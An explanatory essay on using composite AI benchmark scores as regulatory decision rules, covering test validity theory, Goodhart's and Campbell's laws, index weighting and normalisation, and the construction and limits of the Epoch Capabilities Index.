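# Composite scores as decision rules for AI: validity, gaming and human judgement

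## What does it mean to decide by a composite score?

A composite score, or index, combines several measurements into one number. Credit scores and consumer price indices are examples. In artificial intelligence, the measurements are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmark results have begun to have legal consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk (roughly, the risk of harm on a large scale). A developer whose model is classified as posing systemic risk has significantly more obligations.

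Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new language model needs two months of extra safety testing before its developer may release it. The regulator runs three benchmarks: programming problems, questions about laboratory biology, and tasks that take planning over many steps. The model gets 88, 74 and 54 out of 100. These results are the components of the composite score, which is their average, 72. Some months earlier, the regulator published a threshold of 70, meaning the score at which its decision changes. It also published a decision rule, which links a score to an action: every model at 70 or above must go through the extra testing. This model therefore has to go through it, without further debate.

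The regulator could have made nearly every one of these choices differently. Averaging let a strong programming result make up for weak planning, and another way of combining the same three results might have put the model below the threshold. The benchmarks also give no particular reason to set that threshold at 70. The quality that a score should represent is called its construct. Here the regulator cares about danger, but the 72 is based on benchmarks that measure what the model can do. A model with a high score may therefore be fairly harmless, while one with a mediocre score may be very good at something dangerous.

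What action follows from the score is another, separate choice. A magazine could print the 72 in a ranking without requiring anyone to act. The regulator could treat it as a signal, a score that starts or informs a human review but does not settle its outcome. Its staff would then look at the three components, might notice that the high total comes mostly from programming, and would decide for themselves whether two months of testing made sense. Under the rule the regulator published, the score is a mandate, meaning that crossing the threshold requires a fixed action without further judgement. People have long disputed which is wiser. The difference is whether the rule or the reviewers decide the outcome, not how severe it is, since a mandate can require something as mild as filing a form and a review prompted by a signal can end in a ban.

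How much error is acceptable in a score depends on how the score is used. If a two-point fluke makes two models swap places in a magazine ranking, a few readers are misinformed, but the same error at the regulator's threshold means somebody loses two months.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a model that crosses the threshold but poses no unusual danger, and a miss is a dangerous model that stays below it. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a regulator assesses 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Of the 26 models that cross a threshold of 70, 8 are dangerous, so there are 18 false alarms and 2 misses. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 60, another 19 models cross it, one of them dangerous. Misses fall from 2 to 1, and false alarms double to 36. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the regulator needs a better score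 to reduce both.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what each error costs. Call the cost of testing a harmless model $F$ and the cost of letting a dangerous one through $M$, and assume that the extra tests do catch the danger. For a model with probability $p$ of being dangerous, skipping the tests costs $pM$ on average, and running them costs $(1-p)F$. Testing is the cheaper course when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

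$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Of the 19 models that score between 60 and 70, one is dangerous, so $p$ is about 5%. A regulator that thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should test whenever $p$ exceeds 1/51, about 2%, so it should lower the line to 60. A company that reads the same data just as correctly, but thinks a miss is only 10 times as bad, should test only when $p$ exceeds 1/11, about 9%, so it should leave the line at 70.

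The two might weigh things this way because the developer pays for the tests and the delay, while much of the harm from a miss falls on strangers. The difference can also be reversed, since a company that fears lawsuits may dread a miss more than anyone, and a regulator with a small staff may be unable to handle 36 false alarms. Either way, the threshold depends on a judgement about whose losses count and by how much, which statistical work on the score cannot supply.

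### Validity belongs to a use

People who design school and psychological tests have argued for about a century over when a score justifies a decision, and their concept of validity fits the regulator's problem well. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) cites the professional standards of three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, which define validity as how well theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores when somebody proposes to use them for a given purpose. On this definition, a test is valid only for particular uses. The regulator's 72 may be good evidence that one model is a better programmer than another but poor evidence that it needs two months of safety testing.

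The psychologist Samuel Messick, who spent his career at the American testing organisation ETS, did much to establish this view. In the 1970s he distinguished whether a test measures a characteristic well from whether anyone should use it for a particular purpose. Showing that a test is accurate does not settle whether to use it, because its use has consequences that have to be judged separately.

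Even an accurate score does not by itself justify a decision based on it. Suppose that children who score low on a school-readiness test do tend to struggle in kindergarten. To justify holding them back, the school also has to show that low scorers who wait a year do better than they would have done otherwise. Similarly, the regulator's score might identify the dangerous models without error, but the rule would still be useless if two months of extra testing never turned anything up.

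Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how people use it. That is a fair complaint about the word, but a regulator needs both kinds of support, whatever they are called.

Messick's framework was hard to apply, and another measurement theorist, Michael Kane, made it more practical. Kane advises writing out the whole argument from test answers to a decision, claim by claim, then checking each one. The argument usually has four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, describes the first three in plain terms and the evidence each needs.

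Scoring turns what the model did into a mark. The claim is that this mark captures the key aspects of the performance. That claim fails if the answer key contains mistakes, or if an automatic grader rejects a working program over its formatting. The evidence for the claim comes from how the test's makers wrote the questions, built the marking scheme and trained the graders.

Generalisation extends the claim from these particular questions to all the questions the regulator could equally well have asked. Both the number of questions and the way the makers sampled them matter here. If other question sets of the same kind would have given the model anything from 67 to 77, a score of 72 does not show that it belongs above 70. Researchers at ETS developed a cautious test for this situation. They put a wide margin of error around the score, for example at 99% confidence, and classify without much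 reservation only if the whole margin falls on one side of the cutoff.

Extrapolation is the step from a test result to a claim about performance in real life, for example that a model which answers questions about laboratory biology could help someone working in a laboratory. Realistic test conditions support this step, and so does agreement between the scores and something measured outside the test.

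The decision step then goes from "this model can do such things" to "this model must have two more months of testing". That step depends on how bad false alarms and misses would be, and on evidence that the testing helps.

The conclusion depends on every step, so a failure at any of them invalidates it, though the same evidence may still support a more modest conclusion. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A model that solves them accurately can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Claiming that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires a much larger inference, because Salaudeen and colleagues count common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking as parts of human reasoning, and Olympiad problems provide little evidence about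 those.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

The two Olympiad claims also differ in kind. Accuracy on a given textbook's questions is a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, while mathematical reasoning is a construct, which can only be measured indirectly. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. Danger is also a construct, and it is far removed from what an average of three benchmarks measures.

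Several kinds of evidence can help to close that gap. One concerns content validity, the degree to which a test covers the relevant cases. None of the regulator's three benchmarks tests the ability to break into computer networks. If that is one of the dangers the regulator worries about, the score omits it, however the three results are averaged.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts a separately measured outcome. It is called concurrent validity when the score is compared with another trusted assessment made at the same time, such as a week of hands-on probing by specialists, and predictive validity when the score is compared with later events, such as recorded misuse after release. Predictive validity is hard to check for the worst outcomes because the data would come from events that regulators hope never happen.

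Construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, is the most demanding of these. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether solving the Olympiad problems captures all the components of reasoning and nothing else. A score can therefore fail by leaving out part of the construct, or by varying with something irrelevant, such as whether the model saw the questions during training. Two checks are whether the score agrees with other measures of the same construct and whether it diverges from measures of different ones. If the regulator's "danger" score ranks models in exactly the same order as a test of general knowledge, it is hard to justify calling it a measure of danger.

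Messick held that all validity is construct validity and that the other kinds are evidence for it. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the kinds separate, which makes it easier to check a particular claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by members of the same team, summarizes the approach as asking what somebody claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Even a good benchmark can be used to support a bad inference. The brief's example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often cite for inflated claims about reasoning.

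### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The appeal of a single number is mostly practical. A regulator can compare any two models by their scores. It can announce the threshold before anyone knows which companies will be affected, so that developers can plan and officials cannot pick their targets afterwards. An outsider with the same results can recalculate the score and challenge any discrepancy. Shared measures also help people agree on what counts as progress, as Stanford HAI says benchmarks have done for academia and industry. A panel of experts who deliberate in private offers much less of these benefits.

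Announcing the line in advance also tells everyone where it is. The best-known warning about this comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes Britain's experience with the approach it adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked as targets.

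At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart summed this up as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018).

Goodhart's law is best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces those words to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities. Strathern was restating an idea that the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had put in similar terms a year earlier. Goodhart originally said that a relationship between two quantities will tend to collapse.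 The popular version is blunter because it leaves out the relationship and the word "tend".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion in work on evaluating social programmes, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) acknowledges that he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the more it comes under pressures that corrupt it, and the more apt it is to distort and corrupt the social processes it ought to monitor. Goodhart's law covers something close to the first effect, the loss of a number's value as a guide, while Campbell's law also covers the damage to the process itself.

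One of Campbell's own cases shows both. In Texarkana, in the United States, contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the gains in each pupil's test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured what the children knew, as one would expect from Goodhart's law. The children also spent lessons on those answers when they could have been learning something else, which would have harmed them just as much if nobody had ever looked at the scores.

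Campbell thought that using several imperfect indicators might ease the problem, though he mentioned that an earlier critic doubted it. A composite score follows only half of this advice, because it combines several measurements but then makes the decision depend on a single number. Suppose a developer in the regulator's case spends a month lowering its model's score from 72 to 69, using staff who would otherwise have spent that month looking for real dangers. That leaves the regulator with a less informative score and the public with a less carefully examined model.

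## How are many test results combined into one number?

The regulator's average of three benchmark results is about as simple as a composite score can be, but it still required several choices. The standard guide to such choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers scores that rank countries on qualities such as innovation or sustainability, but the same arithmetic applies to AI models. Of the handbook's ten steps, the ones that most affect the final number are choosing the components, putting them on a common scale, weighting them, combining them, and estimating how far off the result could be.

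### Choosing components

The OECD advises builders to define what a score should measure before choosing components that fit, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Many builders instead start from the data they can get, which for AI models means existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They think their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

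Even a single component's score depends on how the tester runs the benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 36% of a mock American mathematics competition in its standard setting and 78% with a large budget for reasoning before it answers. Whoever builds the composite has to choose which figure to use, and Ho and colleagues take the highest. Testers of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, also had to decide how to handle questions that its safeguards blocked. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, they could count a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded that the older model took over on roughly 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. If every task counted equally, scoring all of those as failures could lower the result by up to about eight points.

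### Normalisation

Components often come in different units. One test may report the percentage of correct answers and another the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Normalisation converts them to a common scale, and the OECD lists nine ways to do it. Ranking the models is the simplest, but it throws away how far apart they are. Standardisation subtracts the average result and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Min-max normalisation sets the lowest result to 0 and the highest to 1:

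$$I=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}.$$

If three models score 40, 50 and 60, min-max normalisation gives the middle one 0.5. If a fourth model then scores 90, the model with 50 drops to (50 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.2, although its answers have not changed. If a decision rule required safety testing above a certain composite score, one company's new release could therefore exempt a competitor's model. Min-max normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. If models score between 90 and 92 on one test and between 10 and 90 on another, both ranges are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 2-point gap on the first test counts as much as an 80-point gap on the second.

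A builder can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does this in its proposed index of ten capabilities. For each capability, 0 represents a strong existing baseline and 1 represents a reference level, such as the performance of a team of experts. Adding new models then doesn't change the old scores. But every model above the upper reference level gets a 1, no matter how far above it is.

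### Weighting and combining

Suppose that model A scores 0.90 on a programming test and 0.30 on a biology test, that model B scores 0.60 on both, and that the threshold is 0.62. These are their composite scores under six rules (the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product):

| Rule | Model A | Model B | At or above 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |
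| Average, programming 0.6, biology 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | A |
| Average, programming 0.4, biology 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 | neither |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | neither |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | neither |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |

The models tie when the subjects have equal weight, but A leads if programming counts for more and B leads if biology does. If programming has weight $w$, A's average is $0.30+0.60w$, which reaches the threshold once $w$ is about 0.53. So, although neither has made a factual mistake, a regulator that gives programming a weight of 0.55 puts A through two months of testing, while one that weights the subjects equally does not.

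The OECD holds that "weights are essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which most composite scores use. An index that gives equal weight to three programming tests and one biology test is three-quarters programming, whether or not anyone intended it. A common remedy is to give less weight to components whose results move together, but the OECD is wary of doing this automatically. In one index of how ready countries were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, where 1 would be perfect. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether these are one fact counted twice or two facts that both matter. Some builders ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the components, which at least makes the judgement explicit. The OECD thinks this works for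 up to 10 or 12 components, but becomes too taxing with more.

The weights in an average set an exchange rate between its components. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one extra point in programming makes up for 1.5 points lost in biology, whatever the model's current results. This is compensatory aggregation, in which a high result on one component can make up for a low result on another. The geometric mean is also compensatory, but its exchange rate depends on the model's results. Model A's biology result is a third of its programming result, so a small gain in biology raises its score three times as much as an equal gain in programming. The minimum is non-compensatory, since no improvement in programming can raise Model A's score above 0.30. The OECD suggests non-compensatory rules when the components represent goals that nobody should trade against each other, such as economic growth and a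 healthy environment.

Chojecki's index combines a weighted geometric mean with gates, which are minimum results that a system must reach before it moves up a level. Chojecki calls the composite non-compensatory. By the OECD's definitions, the gates are non-compensatory but the geometric mean is not, because a very strong result can still offset a weak one.

The choice of rule should depend on what the regulator is looking for. If an assistant had to handle both subjects and the pass mark were 0.62, the minimum would be a good rule, because A's weak biology would be the problem. But a model that scores 0.90 on a dangerous skill may be dangerous however bad it is at everything else, and both the geometric mean and the minimum make it look safer than a plain average does. Using the maximum avoids this, as does setting a separate threshold for each dangerous skill.

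### Weights from principal component analysis

Builders who would rather not choose weights can calculate them from the data, most often by principal component analysis (PCA). Picture each model as a point, with one axis for every test. The points form a cloud, and PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its score, and the direction supplies the weights. If $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the standardised results on $k$ tests, the weights solve

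$$\max_{w}\ \operatorname{Var}(w_1z_1+\dots+w_kz_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1^2+\dots+w_k^2=1.$$

Without the condition on the right, anyone could increase the variance indefinitely by making all the weights bigger.

The weights therefore depend on how the results vary together. The OECD counts this as an advantage for comparing countries, since an indicator on which all countries score alike cannot explain why some do better than others. But such weights are a poor guide to risk. If three programming tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and a test of dangerous biology has no correlation with any of them, PCA gives each programming test a weight of 0.58 and the biology test a weight of zero. The resulting score captures 65% of the variation in the four tests, but none of the variation in the biology test. A test that every model on the market passes has no variation,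 so it drops out too, even if passing it means that all of them could help somebody make a pathogen.

PCA weights also change when the data change. The OECD warns that they are sensitive to outliers, to revisions and to small samples.

### Estimating the uncertainty

There are usually several defensible ways to combine test results, so the OECD recommends recalculating a composite score under different choices and publishing the range of results. Model A's average rises from 0.54 to 0.66 as the weight on programming goes from 0.4 to 0.6, while B's stays at 0.60. Chance adds more uncertainty. If each test has 100 questions, B's score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07, so the 0.02 gap between B and the threshold could easily be due to chance.

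### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The discussion so far has assumed that every model took every test, which rarely happens in AI. Ho and colleagues found only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth. Averaging whatever results exist would favour models that took easy tests. The OECD describes ways to estimate missing results, but most of them assume that whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. No statistical test can confirm this, and it is doubtful in AI because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem of cherry-picked results and reduces it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards.

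The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not need the gaps filled. It adapts item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. IRT places the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions on one shared scale. Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks in place of questions, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

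$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

The formula has three unknowns: the model's capability $C_m$, and the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%, and the slope determines how steep the middle is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

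Epoch AI has to infer all these capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores, which is possible because different benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 73%, which by the formula puts Q 10 points above P. Q scores 50% on the second benchmark, so the second must be 10 points harder than the first. Model R takes only the second benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above Q and therefore 20 above P, even though P and R never took the same test.

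With real data, such chains involve hundreds of slightly inconsistent results, and the slopes are also unknown. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate all the values together. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The sum includes only available results. The fit excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they have too little overlap with the rest.

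This method is also compensatory. If the programming and biology tests in the earlier example had equal difficulties and slopes, the formula would predict the same score for a model on both. For model A, the prediction with the smallest squared error would be 0.60, the same as for B, so the two would get the same capability. The method can also double-count. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Still, their overall results do not depend on a few benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median estimate of yearly progress at the frontier was 0.54 units on the paper's scale, against 0.55 with the full set.

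The formula does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to fix two numbers by convention, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

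Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. The two anchor models have no error bars because their ECIs are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

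### Why saturated benchmarks separate models poorly

That requirement about middling scores reflects a general weakness of benchmarks, which is that they barely separate models that get almost everything right. For example, if an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.15, then by the formula a model with an ECI of 150 should score 98.9% and a much stronger one at 160 should score 99.8%. On a test of 500 questions, that is a difference of about four answers, and five mistakes in the answer key would be enough to hide it. If the benchmark had the same slope but a difficulty of 155, the same two models should score 32% and 68%, a difference of roughly 180 answers on a test of the same length.

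Something similar happens in Epoch AI's data for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both scored 91% on it, though the index at that time put them six points apart. Benchmarks that are too hard also fail to distinguish between models, since nearly all of them score close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

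An index that combines old and new benchmarks can therefore cover a much wider range of ability than any one of them, but it needs a steady supply of new benchmarks to keep doing so. The ECI now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index ranks some of Google DeepMind's models. Google DeepMind also funded the research behind it and supplied two of the paper's authors, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

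### Current scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest ECI, 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Small gaps between leading models are hard to interpret. In a table that Epoch AI compiled around August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). All four had 90% intervals about six points wide, and Fable 5's ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Only Fable 5 would have passed a threshold of 162, though all four intervals included that value. Some scores are far less certain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

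A model's ECI can also change after the model's release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. Epoch AI says that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data. The August table gives Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI of 150.0, just below GPT-5 Pro at 150.3. Epoch AI's later page *Claude Opus 4.5* reverses the order, with Opus 4.5 at 152 and GPT-5 Pro at 151. It also lists the best score of any model as 173, one point below the record announced in November, a difference that may well be due to refitting. These shifts matter little for a ranking, but a decision rule with a threshold of 151 would have exempted Opus 4.5 in August and covered it later. A regulator could refer only to one frozen version of the index, but that version would gradually saturate, like any single benchmark.

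### What the index leaves out

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because it should capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. A model's score is informative only when compared with other models' scores. Highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

Less extreme specialisation is common among leading models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite a PCA that Greg Burnham ran on nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched what the ECI measures. A single capability score omits the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", a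 mixture of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics that is typical of Claude models.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. The first two keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but estimate each model's capability only from benchmarks in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cybersecurity index. A regulator worried about hacking should therefore look at that index, because the general ECI provides little direct information about it.

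A more basic doubt is whether equal gains on the scale mean equal progress. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability* disputes that any current measure works this way. It compares the ECI with the time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. The essay argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither really measures capability. Epoch AI's figures fit the first claim, since a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the benchmark data about as well as the S-shaped curve,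 so the data do not settle the shape of the scale either. The shape hardly matters for deciding which of two models is stronger, but it matters a good deal to anyone who reads the slope of the index as the speed of progress, as Anthropic does with its internal version, the AECI.

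## Does one number measure what the decision is about?

A regulator can rely on a carefully built index only if its benchmarks share a common quality, that quality is capability, and capability rises and falls with the danger or benefit that the decision is about. Researchers have good evidence that benchmarks share a common quality, mixed evidence about what that quality is, and much less evidence that it tracks danger.

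### Do benchmarks share a common factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general ability. Researchers still use factor analysis, which grew out of that work, to look for hidden qualities that could explain why results move together. In the simplest version a single factor connects all the benchmarks, and the standardised result of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

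$$z_{mb}=\lambda_b\,g_m+\varepsilon_{mb}.$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's level on the factor, the loading $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is what is specific to that benchmark. If nothing else connects two benchmarks, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 should have a correlation of 0.81. PCA is similar, but it mixes what the benchmarks share with what is specific to each.

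Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied factor analysis to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026. The study used 96 entries, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with results on all twelve benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test things like academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions, and four are "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

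Zhu compared the data with tables of random numbers of the same size to find out how many factors the data could support. The strongest pattern in the real data accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, above the cutoff of 1.8 from the random tables. The next strongest accounted for only 0.9 of a benchmark, below its cutoff of 1.6, so the test supports only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

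Other researchers have also found that one factor dominates. Zhu cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. The number of smaller factors is less clear. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight with 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding which factors to keep.

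The best argument for a general index is that a model that does well on eleven benchmarks will probably do well on the twelfth, so one number can summarise most of the differences between models.

### Is the common factor capability?

Among children aged three to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. But height does not measure verbal ability, and it hardly helps predict which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. Benchmark results could be correlated for a similar reason, since nearly all of them improve as newer and larger models come out.

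In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark's results that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided beforehand that only a drop of 15 points or more would count as confirmation, so the 14.9-point drop narrowly missed the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the drop was 24 points.

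The factor could be real even though it is linked to release date. Newer models are better because their developers had better data and methods, and the adjustment removes that progress along with everything else that changes over time. But the link does limit the index's uses. The index should quite reliably separate a model from 2024 from one from 2026. A regulator deciding which of this autumn's models need extra testing can't count on the same accuracy, much as height stops being useful once all the children are ten.

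Size is the other suspect. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared three ways of inferring capabilities from benchmark results, using a large set of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard:

- Latent factor models, which social scientists borrowed from human testing, infer capabilities only from the scores. They leave out model size, and Kearns found that their main factor was largely a stand-in for it.
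- Scaling laws, which computer scientists developed, predict performance from the size of a model. The version that Kearns tested first compresses the scores with PCA and then uses the result to predict other scores. It makes no allowance for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks it has.
- Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model combines the two. Size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some error.

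The combined model fitted the data better than the factor models, even after a penalty for complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size no longer appeared. It also predicted results on benchmarks not used in the fit more accurately than the scaling-law model.

A naive index partly measures model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between Kearns's test results was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part that size could predict. Most of the correlation remained, which suggests that these results share something besides size. This matters because a regulator can ask a developer how large a model is without running any benchmarks, so an index is worth computing only for what it adds to that information.

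### What one number leaves out

Zhu also tested whether a single number loses useful information. Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its results from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then using three factor scores. The factor scores were re-estimated each time without the entries whose results were being predicted, so that the answers could not leak into the predictions.

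The plain average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, and the three factors explained 81%. That gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The three factors also did better on average at predicting the eight other benchmarks. These results are for linear methods, which add up weighted predictors. The plain average did better with methods based on decision trees, though those methods fitted the economic benchmarks less well.

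The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. This is compatible with the prediction result, because with only 96 entries a second factor has to be fairly large to stand out from noise, whereas a prediction test can detect a small improvement. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which kind of test it passed. The study can't show how well academic tests alone would predict performance on an economic benchmark, because the predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks.

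An average gain of four percentage points can also hide large differences for particular models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from Epoch AI's own figures. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 at the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On the software engineering index, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A rule with a threshold of 165 would have caught only Astra if it used the ECI, and only Fable 5.1 if it used the software engineering index.

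### An audit of a capability scale

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale much like the ECI, using 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, to study how fast AI is getting cheaper. Zhu registered tests in advance, then used them to audit the scale along the four steps of Kane's argument. The results were one failure, one open question and two passes that are weaker than they sound.

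A model that saw a benchmark's questions during training, a problem called contamination, will score higher on it than its capability warrants. Zhu planned to check for this by comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication, focusing on ten "anchor" benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones. The comparison was impossible for seven of the ten because nearly every model came out after the benchmark did. As a backup, Zhu tested whether equally capable models from different years scored differently on the same benchmark. They did on six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

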